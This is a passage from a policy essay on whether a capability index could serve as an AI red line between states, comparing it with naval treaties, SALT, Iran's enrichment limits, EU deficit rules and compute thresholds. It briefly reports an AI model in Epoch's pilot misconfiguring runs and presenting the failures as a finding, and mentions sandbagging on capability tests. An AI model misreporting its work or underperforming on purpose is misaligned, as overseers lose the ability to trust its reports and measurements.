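After removing the general factor, Burnham found one more component that was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on this component were good at operating a computer over many steps and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their index's errors. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models did the reverse.

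The differences have persisted in newer models. Epoch also calculates separate indices for particular fields, scaled to match the general one. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 overall at the time, scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored two points lower than Astra overall but reached 167 in software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the general index still gives a fair idea of each model's level in both fields.

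Larger gaps appear when the tests cover more of what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, was also lead author of the MAIM proposal, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with middling marks in all ten abilities could also score 57 per cent and pose quite different risks.

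Those scores are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still falls well behind them in important parts of many tasks. The gaps no longer come from simple errors, which Mollick says makes them harder to describe. Writing benchmarks for them is presumably harder too.

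### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch has tested how well its index predicts performance on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks drawn from the group's ordinary work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help, and Epoch graded the output against the standard it expects of employees. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

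*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models on 17 November. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level at the top of the index.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
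| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |

OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index and nothing on the work tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight on the index and 17 on the work tasks. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, and there were only 11 tasks in October, so a few unusual results could account for part of the gap. Another plausible explanation is a weakness described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Most benchmarks state the problem precisely, so they would hardly register that weakness.

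A different test of practical work reverses the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields they consider especially valuable for advanced AI, despite its poor results in software engineering. A state would regard Anthropic's model as clearly more advanced if it drew its line on Epoch's work tasks, but would regard GPT-6.2 Astra as more advanced if it used GDPx.

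Practical usefulness can also rise faster than a general score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects in which a model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best model reached 2.5 per cent when the benchmark came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, nearly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3 per cent. A client rejects a project that is nearly good enough, so a modest improvement in ability can turn many failures into successes. Similarly, a government might find that a small rise in the score takes a rival's system from useless to reliable at a military task.

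### What a rival state would want from its models

The case for the general index is strongest in cyber operations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level on it in October, and Mantell and Stewart report that the two models were also level on Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range yet built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. These are general-purpose models, so broad ability and hacking skill have at least risen together.

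Even so, a government worried about hacking would do better to measure hacking ability. Epoch's cyber index draws on benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and it already covers Chinese models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses it to place GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about where the best closed models stood six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it, but a government could not run the same tests on a model that its rival kept secret. Some of the cyber scores are also based on only a few tests.

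The index's link to METR's time horizon is useful for judging AI research ability, since a model that can work alone for longer can take over more of a project. But Epoch's office tasks suggest that research requires other abilities too. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. An automated laboratory that made such mistakes would waste much of its computing power, however well its models wrote code. For the same reason, it seems sensible that the GDPx benchmark separates AI's contribution to its own improvement from software engineering.

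In biology, the general index mostly measures knowledge. One of the most heavily weighted benchmarks in Burnham's general factor is a set of graduate-level science questions. Being able to answer them helps somewhat in planning an experiment, but it falls far short of what is needed to design a working protein or guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

Military planning is the least certain case. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, groups the index's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these tests planning a campaign or moving supplies under attack, and GDPx has no military field either. A government would have to assume that the general factor extends to such work, or run its own secret tests, which a rival could reasonably refuse to accept as the basis for a red line.

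### Specialised systems

For some military purposes, a state needs only a specialised model. Burnham gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot answer an exam question about them. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. It also gives a general score only to models with results on at least four benchmarks. A system like AlphaFold would therefore have no score, and a red line at 150 would not apply to it unless the agreement also covered unscored systems.

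Convincing examples of specialisation from 2026 are harder to find among language models. General models have the best results in hacking, and Epoch's field indices for mathematics and software engineering differ by only a few points. This suggests that specialising has so far had only a limited advantage over building a better general model for work that relies on reading, reasoning and writing code. Specialised systems are still a more obvious problem for a general index when the work relies on a particular kind of data, such as protein structures or submarine sonar signals.

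### Models trained under a limit

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

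A red line would hold in a deep world, because a rival could not become much better at hacking without raising its general score. In a contingent world, the rival could stop paying for the abilities that raise its score and spend the money on hacking. Burnham sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which were excellent at coding but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though that training might also improve other abilities.

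A high correlation between benchmarks does not prove that one score can stand for AI capability, because it describes models whose developers had no reason to separate the abilities. Height and weight are correlated among adults, but that correlation is little help in predicting how much weight a person of fixed height could gain if paid to. Much of the correlation between benchmarks also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

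In an invented example, a model's general score and its hacking score each equal a shared ability plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the shared ability has a standard deviation of 10 across several years of models, the correlation between the scores is 100/109, or about 0.92. Among models from a single season, where the shared ability has a standard deviation of only 3, the correlation falls to 9/18, or 0.5, even though both scores still depend on the shared ability in the same way.

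Even with a correlation of 0.92, a rival could find a model that hacks better than its general score predicts. Among models with the same general score, hacking scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the rival tried 100 variants with that general score and kept the one with the highest hacking score, it could expect that score to be about 10 points above the prediction. Full training runs are too expensive to repeat 100 times, but cheaper variations on one trained model may be affordable. This calculation assumes that the rival only selects from the kinds of model that developers already build. Deliberate training could produce a combination of general and hacking scores outside the range found in those models.

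The commercial record is some evidence that a developer couldn't easily stay under the red line by building a narrow model. A company would save a great deal of money if it could build an outstanding programming or hacking model without paying for general ability, yet the leading models in those fields are general. But companies also sell one model to many kinds of customer, and they lose nothing by having a high general score. A state under threat of sabotage would have a much stronger reason to look for narrow designs.

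Researchers could measure the gap by training models to be as good as possible at hacking while keeping their general score below a fixed limit, then repeating this with larger budgets. They would need to grade the hacking on fresh tests, since a model can learn the tests it trains on, and to confirm that the low general score reflected real weakness rather than sandbagging. If the largest gap stayed at a few points as the budget grew, a single score would be a reasonable basis for a red line. If the gap kept widening, a limit on the score would constrain the rival less each year.

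The same experiment would be needed for AI research and biology, because a result about hacking may not apply to them. Burnham suggests a cheaper test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw. Even a good result would concern models built for ordinary customers, so it would be weaker evidence about a state that was trying to separate the abilities. The training experiment would address that case, but any successful design would also help a rival evade the line.

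## How states chose a number to limit, and what they did once it was fixed

Nobody has run such an experiment on AI, but governments have lived under numerical limits on warships, missiles and budget deficits, and historians know in some detail how they responded. Governments argued over what to count before the limits took effect. Countries differ in what they already own and what they can make cheaply, so any measure restricts one of them more than the others. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states often negotiate limits partly to gain a military advantage. Most of the limits below come from treaties, which every party signed in return for something, whereas a state can announce a red line on its own. But a government that obeys either kind of limit has the same reason to look for what the limit doesn't cover.

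### Tonnage and guns at sea

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets of battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington, together with France and Italy, that limited these fleets by weight. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre.

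Tonnage was a practical unit because heavier guns and thicker armour need a bigger hull, which takes years to build and is hard to hide. Each country had to report the weight, length, width and draught of every new capital ship and aircraft carrier, so other navies could check the weight against the dimensions. The treaty counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers, so a ship could carry more fuel without using up any more of its country's allowance. This probably suited the Americans and the British, whose ships had to cross oceans.

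The ratio of 10 to 6 between American and Japanese battleships favored the United States. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in the waters near its own coast, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. France ratified the treaty but objected to the ratios, declaring that they did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

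The conference set no total for those other types. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the argument grew so heated that the delegates gave up on setting a total. They agreed only that no warship other than a capital ship or carrier could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. The figures came from an existing British design, the Hawkins class.

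A navy could now build as many cruisers as it could afford, but none larger than the treaty allowed, so the maximum became the standard design. The American Pensacola class carried ten 8-inch guns and displaced 9,100 tons. Japan's Myōkō class carried ten guns of almost the same size but displaced about 11,600 tons, well over the limit. In *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), an essay for CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, the former American official Eric Edelman concludes that the treaty channelled competition into the types of ship it did not restrict.

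Carriers offered two more ways around the limits. Negotiators deliberately allowed each country to convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A U.S. Navy history suggests that this encouraged countries, perhaps unintentionally, to turn battleship and battlecruiser hulls into carriers. The second was a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to existing ships. The United States used it to justify building its two conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, at 36,000 tons each.

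The second loophole was the treaty's definition of a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. The treaty limited Japan to 81,000 tons of carriers, so Japan designed *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons that would not count toward the limit, and began building it in November 1929. During construction, the navy doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48 and had to add a second hangar on top of the first. This made the narrow ship top-heavy and barely stable in rough seas. *Ryūjō* returned to the shipyard within a year of completion, and by 1936 repairs and alterations had pushed it above 10,000 tons.

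The exemption had ended by then. Five months after work on *Ryūjō* started, the naval powers signed a new treaty in London that counted every ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft as a carrier, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan never completed another carrier of the same type.

The London treaty also set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It divided cruisers into two types by gun calibre, with the line at 6.1 inches, and allowed the United States more of the heavier-gunned type and Britain more of the lighter.

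| Tons allowed by the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. The United States could give up any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each one. If it exchanged all three, its cruiser total would be 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's. The negotiators had evidently chosen the rate to make the two totals equal. Japan got 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

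Japan responded with the Mogami class, begun in 1931. These cruisers carried fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, so they counted as light cruisers. But the designers had planned for the navy to fit larger guns later, and from 1939, after Japan had left the treaty system, the navy replaced the 6.1-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns. Japan declared that each ship weighed 8,500 tons, although the design weight was 9,500 and the ships weighed more than 11,000 on trials. In 1935 the head of British warship design suggested that Japan was lying about the weight of its ships.

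A further treaty in 1936, which Japan did not sign, dealt with ships close to a boundary by forbidding a range of sizes. Until 1943, its signatories could not begin a standard capital ship of less than 17,500 tons, or any capital ship with main guns smaller than 10 inches. This left a wide gap between the largest permitted cruiser and the smallest permitted battleship.

Despite the evasion, the naval limits stopped a great deal of building. The Washington treaty's scrapping tables include thirteen unfinished American capital ships, six unfinished Japanese ones, and four that Britain was building or planning. Japan also gave up eight that it had not started. Governments short of money after the war might have cancelled some of these ships anyway. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not begin new capital ships until late 1931, and the London treaty extended this pause to the end of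 1936 for the United States, Britain and Japan. CSBA's essay accepts that the treaties at first slowed the arms race of the 1920s, before German and Japanese rearmament overwhelmed them.

Evasion also left Japan with unstable hulls and, on the Mogami class, cracked welds. The British remark about cardboard shows that a false declaration could arouse suspicion, although suspicion alone didn't stop the ships. The strongest argument against the treaties is that limiting a widely feared weapon can speed up the arrival of its successor. Four of the cancelled hulls, two American and two Japanese, became large aircraft carriers, which turned out to matter more in the Pacific war than the battleships that the negotiators had worried about.

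### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. One limited missile defences, and the bargaining over it shows how quickly a government's preferred number can change. The Nixon administration first wanted a defence system with a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase only because the vice-president broke a tie. Defense Department officials therefore decided that a strict limit would at least hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted in principle.

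Congress then seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected missile fields. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Defense Department wanted four American sites for each Soviet one, and US negotiators later came down to two for one. The department's last idea was to give the United States thousands of short-range interceptors and limit the Soviet Union to its one site around Moscow. Nixon rejected this as impossible to negotiate, and the treaty gave each side two sites, later reduced to one. It banned testing of more exotic defences but allowed research that stopped short of testing, which suited the side that expected to lead in electronics and computing.

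The other agreement froze offensive missiles for five years and counted launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. They could have up to 710 and 950 submarine launchers respectively if they retired older missiles. Launchers were the natural unit because the Soviet Union had always refused inspections on its territory, and satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction but could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

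The United States accepted the lower numbers partly because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not count, and was already fitting missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). The two governments had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970, but each proposed terms that the other was bound to refuse. The United States had already tested MIRVs, and it wanted a ban on further tests, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested them, wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing, without inspections.

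Within a few years, the United States had 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each, or roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union started later but had larger missiles, which could carry more. Its 308 heaviest could deliver up to ten warheads each, or about 3,000 in all. Across all strategic forces, including bombers, the American total rose from about 5,700 warheads in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet total from about 2,500 to 5,000.

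The number of warheads, which the limit did not count, had favoured the United States but now alarmed Americans. Critics warned that a "window of vulnerability" would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would have enough warheads to threaten America's much smaller number of land-based missiles. MIRVs matter for a first strike because one missile can destroy several silos. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that one warhead always destroys one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must fire all 1,000 missiles to disarm the other side. With ten, it needs to fire only 100 and keeps 900 in reserve.

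Later treaties counted different things. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, limited launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and how many warheads each type of missile could carry. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads and added inspections. New START, signed in 2010, set a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads but counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever its load. According to CSBA's essay, the United States and Russia could therefore increase their actual holdings under a treaty meant to reduce them, and Russia did so.

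New START is now defunct, and Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* doubts that another treaty of equal ceilings could replace it, because China's arsenal has grown from roughly 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600. The United States cannot accept a limit that lets China and Russia each match it, and those two would refuse one that kept their combined total below the American level, so no common limit would suit all three even if they agreed on how to count.

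SALT I did less than the naval treaties. The United States had started to deploy multiple warheads on its missiles before the agreement, so the limit on launchers did not cause that, although it gave both sides another reason to add warheads. The freeze stopped the growth in Soviet silos, which had been faster than Americans expected for much of the previous decade. It also established that each side would let the other monitor it by satellite, and later treaties built on that. But the number of warheads, which was what mattered to anyone who feared a first strike, nearly doubled in seven years without a violation of the limit on launchers.

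### What a line permits

Lebovic thinks Americans debating the Soviet arsenal were misled by measures such as the number of missiles and warheads, explosive power, and the weight each side's rockets could lift. These measures lost their importance when Soviet leaders accepted inspections and cuts between 1987 and 1991. Hawks changed their minds about Soviet aims even though the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had not changed significantly.

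The same essay applies the argument to Iran, where the line was a threat of force as well as a matter for negotiation. It uses the term "green lights" for activities that an agreement allows. A state that announces an exact red line unintentionally gives a green light too, by signalling that the other side can "snuggle up to the line". In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Iran kept its stock under a threshold but continued to expand its enrichment beyond what its energy programme needed. Lebovic notes that more centrifuges making low-enriched uranium were at least as great a danger as a larger stock of medium-enriched uranium, since they could eventually supply a large arsenal.

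Other lines had different weaknesses. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and almost every nuclear power has conducted one, but Iran could have hidden a large stock of material before testing, and an attacker would then have had many more targets to find. Some American hawks preferred to act on evidence of bad intent, such as a country breaking its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That line is early enough to leave time to respond, but it risks a war over misread evidence, as happened with Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003.

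The choice also depended on who would have to enforce the line. Israel wanted an earlier one than the United States did, partly because its air force was less able to refuel aircraft in flight and destroy deeply buried sites. Once Iran had moved its equipment underground, an Israeli threat to attack would have been much weaker, while an American one would have remained credible. A state that plans to deter an AI programme by sabotage would have a similar reason to prefer an early measure, such as chips arriving at a datacentre, if it doubted it could sabotage the finished model.

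The July 2015 agreement set several limits. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000, with about 5,000 of them enriching uranium, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. But most of them expired after 10 or 15 years, and critics feared that Iran would wait until then. According to Lebovic, whether people shared this fear depended on what they believed about Iran's goals, which could not be determined by counting centrifuges.

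This is a strong criticism of relying on numbers alone, but it offers no substitute. Lebovic concedes that intentions are opaque and can change. A state making a threat also has to tell its rival what to avoid doing, and a rival told "do not intend to dominate us" has no way to show that it has complied. Intent is more useful for deciding how much it matters that a rival is nearing the line. By some technical measures Japan and South Korea were closer to a bomb than Iran was, and nobody threatened to attack them.

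### A limit on budget deficits

Arms treaties are too few for statistical study, and their signatories hide much of what they build, so a fiscal rule in the European Union offers better data. Since the 1990s, EU governments have promised to keep their annual deficits below 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and their public debt below 60 per cent. The two limits are consistent, because a country that runs a 3 per cent deficit every year while its economy grows by 5 per cent in money terms ends up with debt of roughly 60 per cent. In practice, the EU enforced the limit on deficits, which governments can control from year to year, far more than the limit on debt.

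The deficit leaves out some borrowing. If a government borrows money to buy shares in a state railway, the accounts may record an investment rather than spending, so the debt rises and the deficit doesn't. Economists call the difference a stock-flow adjustment:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment.

Suppose a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion borrows €45 billion in a year. If it records €16 billion of this as investment in public companies, it reports a deficit of €29 billion, or 2.9 per cent of GDP, and satisfies the rule, even though its debt has grown by 4.5 per cent of GDP.

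Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?*, tested whether governments were doing this deliberately. A large adjustment doesn't prove intent by itself, because adjustments also have other causes, such as exchange rate changes that alter the value of foreign debt. They therefore used data from many EU countries over many years to examine whether the relationship between adjustments and deficits changed once the Stability and Growth Pact, which enforces the rule, was in place. They found that governments substituted adjustments for deficits under the pact, especially for the part of the deficit that comes from recessions, when cutting spending or raising taxes hurts most.

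That pattern fits the two-ability model, in which a rival moves more effort elsewhere the more it loses to the limit. It also fits an earlier economic model by Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti, which von Hagen and Wolff set out to test. In that model, a government weighs the burden of obeying the rule against the damage to its reputation if outsiders notice the accounting tricks. The evidence is observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the result. It is still firmer than anything in the naval or missile record, because published accounts show both the quantity the rule measures and the one it leaves out.

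The deficit limit also led many governments to cut their deficits in the 1990s, when exceeding it could have kept them out of the euro. Once they were members, the penalty looked less certain, and in 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany after both had exceeded 3 per cent. Because the EU also collects debt figures, two economists were able to detect the evasion. In 2011 the EU made its debt limit enforceable too, with a required pace of reduction, so the hidden borrowing counted again. A 2024 reform made growth in net spending the main figure the EU monitors.

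### Which AI measures would restrict which state

These revisions were slow. The rule that counted small carriers came eight years after the Washington treaty, a ratified limit on all kinds of strategic warhead came nineteen years after SALT I, and an enforceable limit on debt came fourteen years after the pact. By contrast, the 20-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took little more than a year. If an AI agreement took eight years to close a loophole, the systems it was meant to cover would no longer be in use by then.

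The United States and China also differ in ways that would shape the argument over what to count. American companies can buy the best AI chips, while China can legally import only second-tier ones. American models have the highest index scores. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Neither government has publicly set out a negotiating position on such measures, so what follows is inference from these differences.

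A limit on training compute would probably restrict the United States first, because its companies have more chips to put into one run. It could even put China ahead. Suppose that the largest American run uses 10 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 2, but Chinese developers have learned to get 1.5 times as much out of each unit. Without a limit, America leads 10 to 3. If both sides stop at 1 unit, China leads 1.5 to 1. A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a reason to economise, but American companies publish little about their methods and may be more efficient, in which case the limit would leave them with a smaller lead.

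The choice of unit would matter as much as it did for missiles. A limit on the number of chips would favour the state with faster chips, just as a limit on launchers favoured the state that could put more warheads on each. If two countries each had a million chips but one country's were three times as fast, that country could perform three times as many operations per second. China would therefore have good reason to insist on limiting total operations per second, and the United States to prefer a chip count. Both would then argue over memory and the connections between chips, which also affect how useful a datacentre is.

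A ceiling on an index score would restrict whoever reaches it first, which at present would be an American company. China could keep improving until it caught up. But if both sides had equally good models, the one with five times the computing power could run about five times as many copies, which the score would not measure. The United States could therefore lose its lead in model quality but keep its advantage in computing power, so China might demand a limit on computing power as well.

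Open release matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. Anyone can test a published Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 on their own machines, including with its safeguards removed. Chinese officials could test an American model only in the form its developer sells, unless the company cooperated. Test-based lines would therefore be easier to verify for Chinese models as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them, though a developer under threat could stop publishing. Open release also creates a problem that warships never posed, because someone in a third country could train a published model further and take it over the line. The two governments would then have to decide whether the original developer had crossed it.

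| Measure | Probably restricts first | Left uncounted, and who gains from that |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | United States | Efficiency of training methods (unclear); number of copies run (United States) |
| Number of chips | United States | Speed of each chip (United States) |
| Total chip performance | United States | Efficiency (unclear) |
| Capability index | United States | Number of copies run (United States) |
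| Publication of weights above a set ability | China | Closed models (United States) |
| Speed-up of AI research | United States | Better models from larger budgets or more data (unclear) |

An agreement would also have to say which country's total a datacentre counts toward. The naval treaties covered ships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" each signatory, and banned any transfer of warships to foreign navies so that no signatory could keep extra ships in another country's navy. American companies build datacentres in other countries, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. A count by location would leave that rented computing power out of China's total, and so would a count by owner, which would assign it to the company that owns the chips.

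Most of these measures would restrict the United States first because it is ahead, so an American government would want something in exchange, as Japan did in 1922. It might accept a ceiling on scores if China agreed to admit inspectors or to stop publishing the weights of models above a certain ability. Such a bargain would be risky for both sides because it depends on the present gap. The United States was content to leave warheads uncounted in 1972 but was alarmed by them before the end of the decade. If China learned to make its own leading chips, a count of chips that favoured the United States at signing could favour China a few years later.

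## Growing under limits on computing power and chips

The best-documented cases of substitution in AI come from limits on inputs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips companies may sell to China, and American and European lawmakers have since imposed duties on developers based on how much computing power they use to train a model. The thresholds are exact, and much of the response to them has been public. None of them carries a threat of sabotage, so they are better evidence of how developers and chip designers react to a numerical limit than of how a government would react to a threat.

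### Why drafters count operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), published by MIRI in November 2025, sets out a draft treaty that limits training compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they accept compute as a stand-in because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer does know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The number of operations is fairly easy to define, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. The chips are also expensive, specialised and needed in the thousands. As a precedent, the paper cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

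There is also a practical reason to act before training, since a limit that applied only to finished models would come too late. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that had trained a dangerous model could not prove to its rival that it had deleted every copy.

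### The caps and the laws

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs are not overseen. The treaty caps further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

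These are strict limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the cap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The thresholds now in law are higher, and developers may cross them. In the European Union, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). California's law, which has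 applied since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Orrick, 2025).

Fixed thresholds like these go out of date quickly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April, Bertuzzi (2026) described the European threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon exceed, and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Ordinary growth in training runs will push many unremarkable models over the threshold, while models below it keep getting better.

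### More ability from the same count

Better algorithms are the most familiar reason that AI capability can grow under these limits. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the operations, researchers call it a threefold gain in efficiency. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the fewest operations so far. It finds a median gain of 16 and, after weighting some levels more heavily, a mean of about 60.

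| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the required compute to halve | What a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is worth after two years, in FLOP at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 16× | 3 months | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 60× | 2 months | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

By Epoch's best guess, a developer that obeyed the draft treaty's cap for two years could then train a model about as good as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Small clusters also become more of a problem. If 16 chips are the most a state can safely leave unmonitored today, a threefold yearly gain cuts the safe number to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

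The estimates are uncertain, partly because companies seldom disclose training compute and benchmarks become less useful over time. Epoch mentions calculations from a handful of models that imply a 30,000-fold gain per year, which is implausible. A developer that tunes its models to benchmarks will also appear more efficient than it is.

Much of the gain may come from better data. Epoch compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. A tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch attributes most of such gains to data, including careful filtering, text written by other models, and practice environments on which developers spend billions of dollars. Nobody has cleanly measured how much data alone contributes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same training compute as GPT-3 but does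 far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a twofold to fivefold yearly gain from data and algorithms combined. According to the International AI Safety Report, GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks, probably with less training compute.

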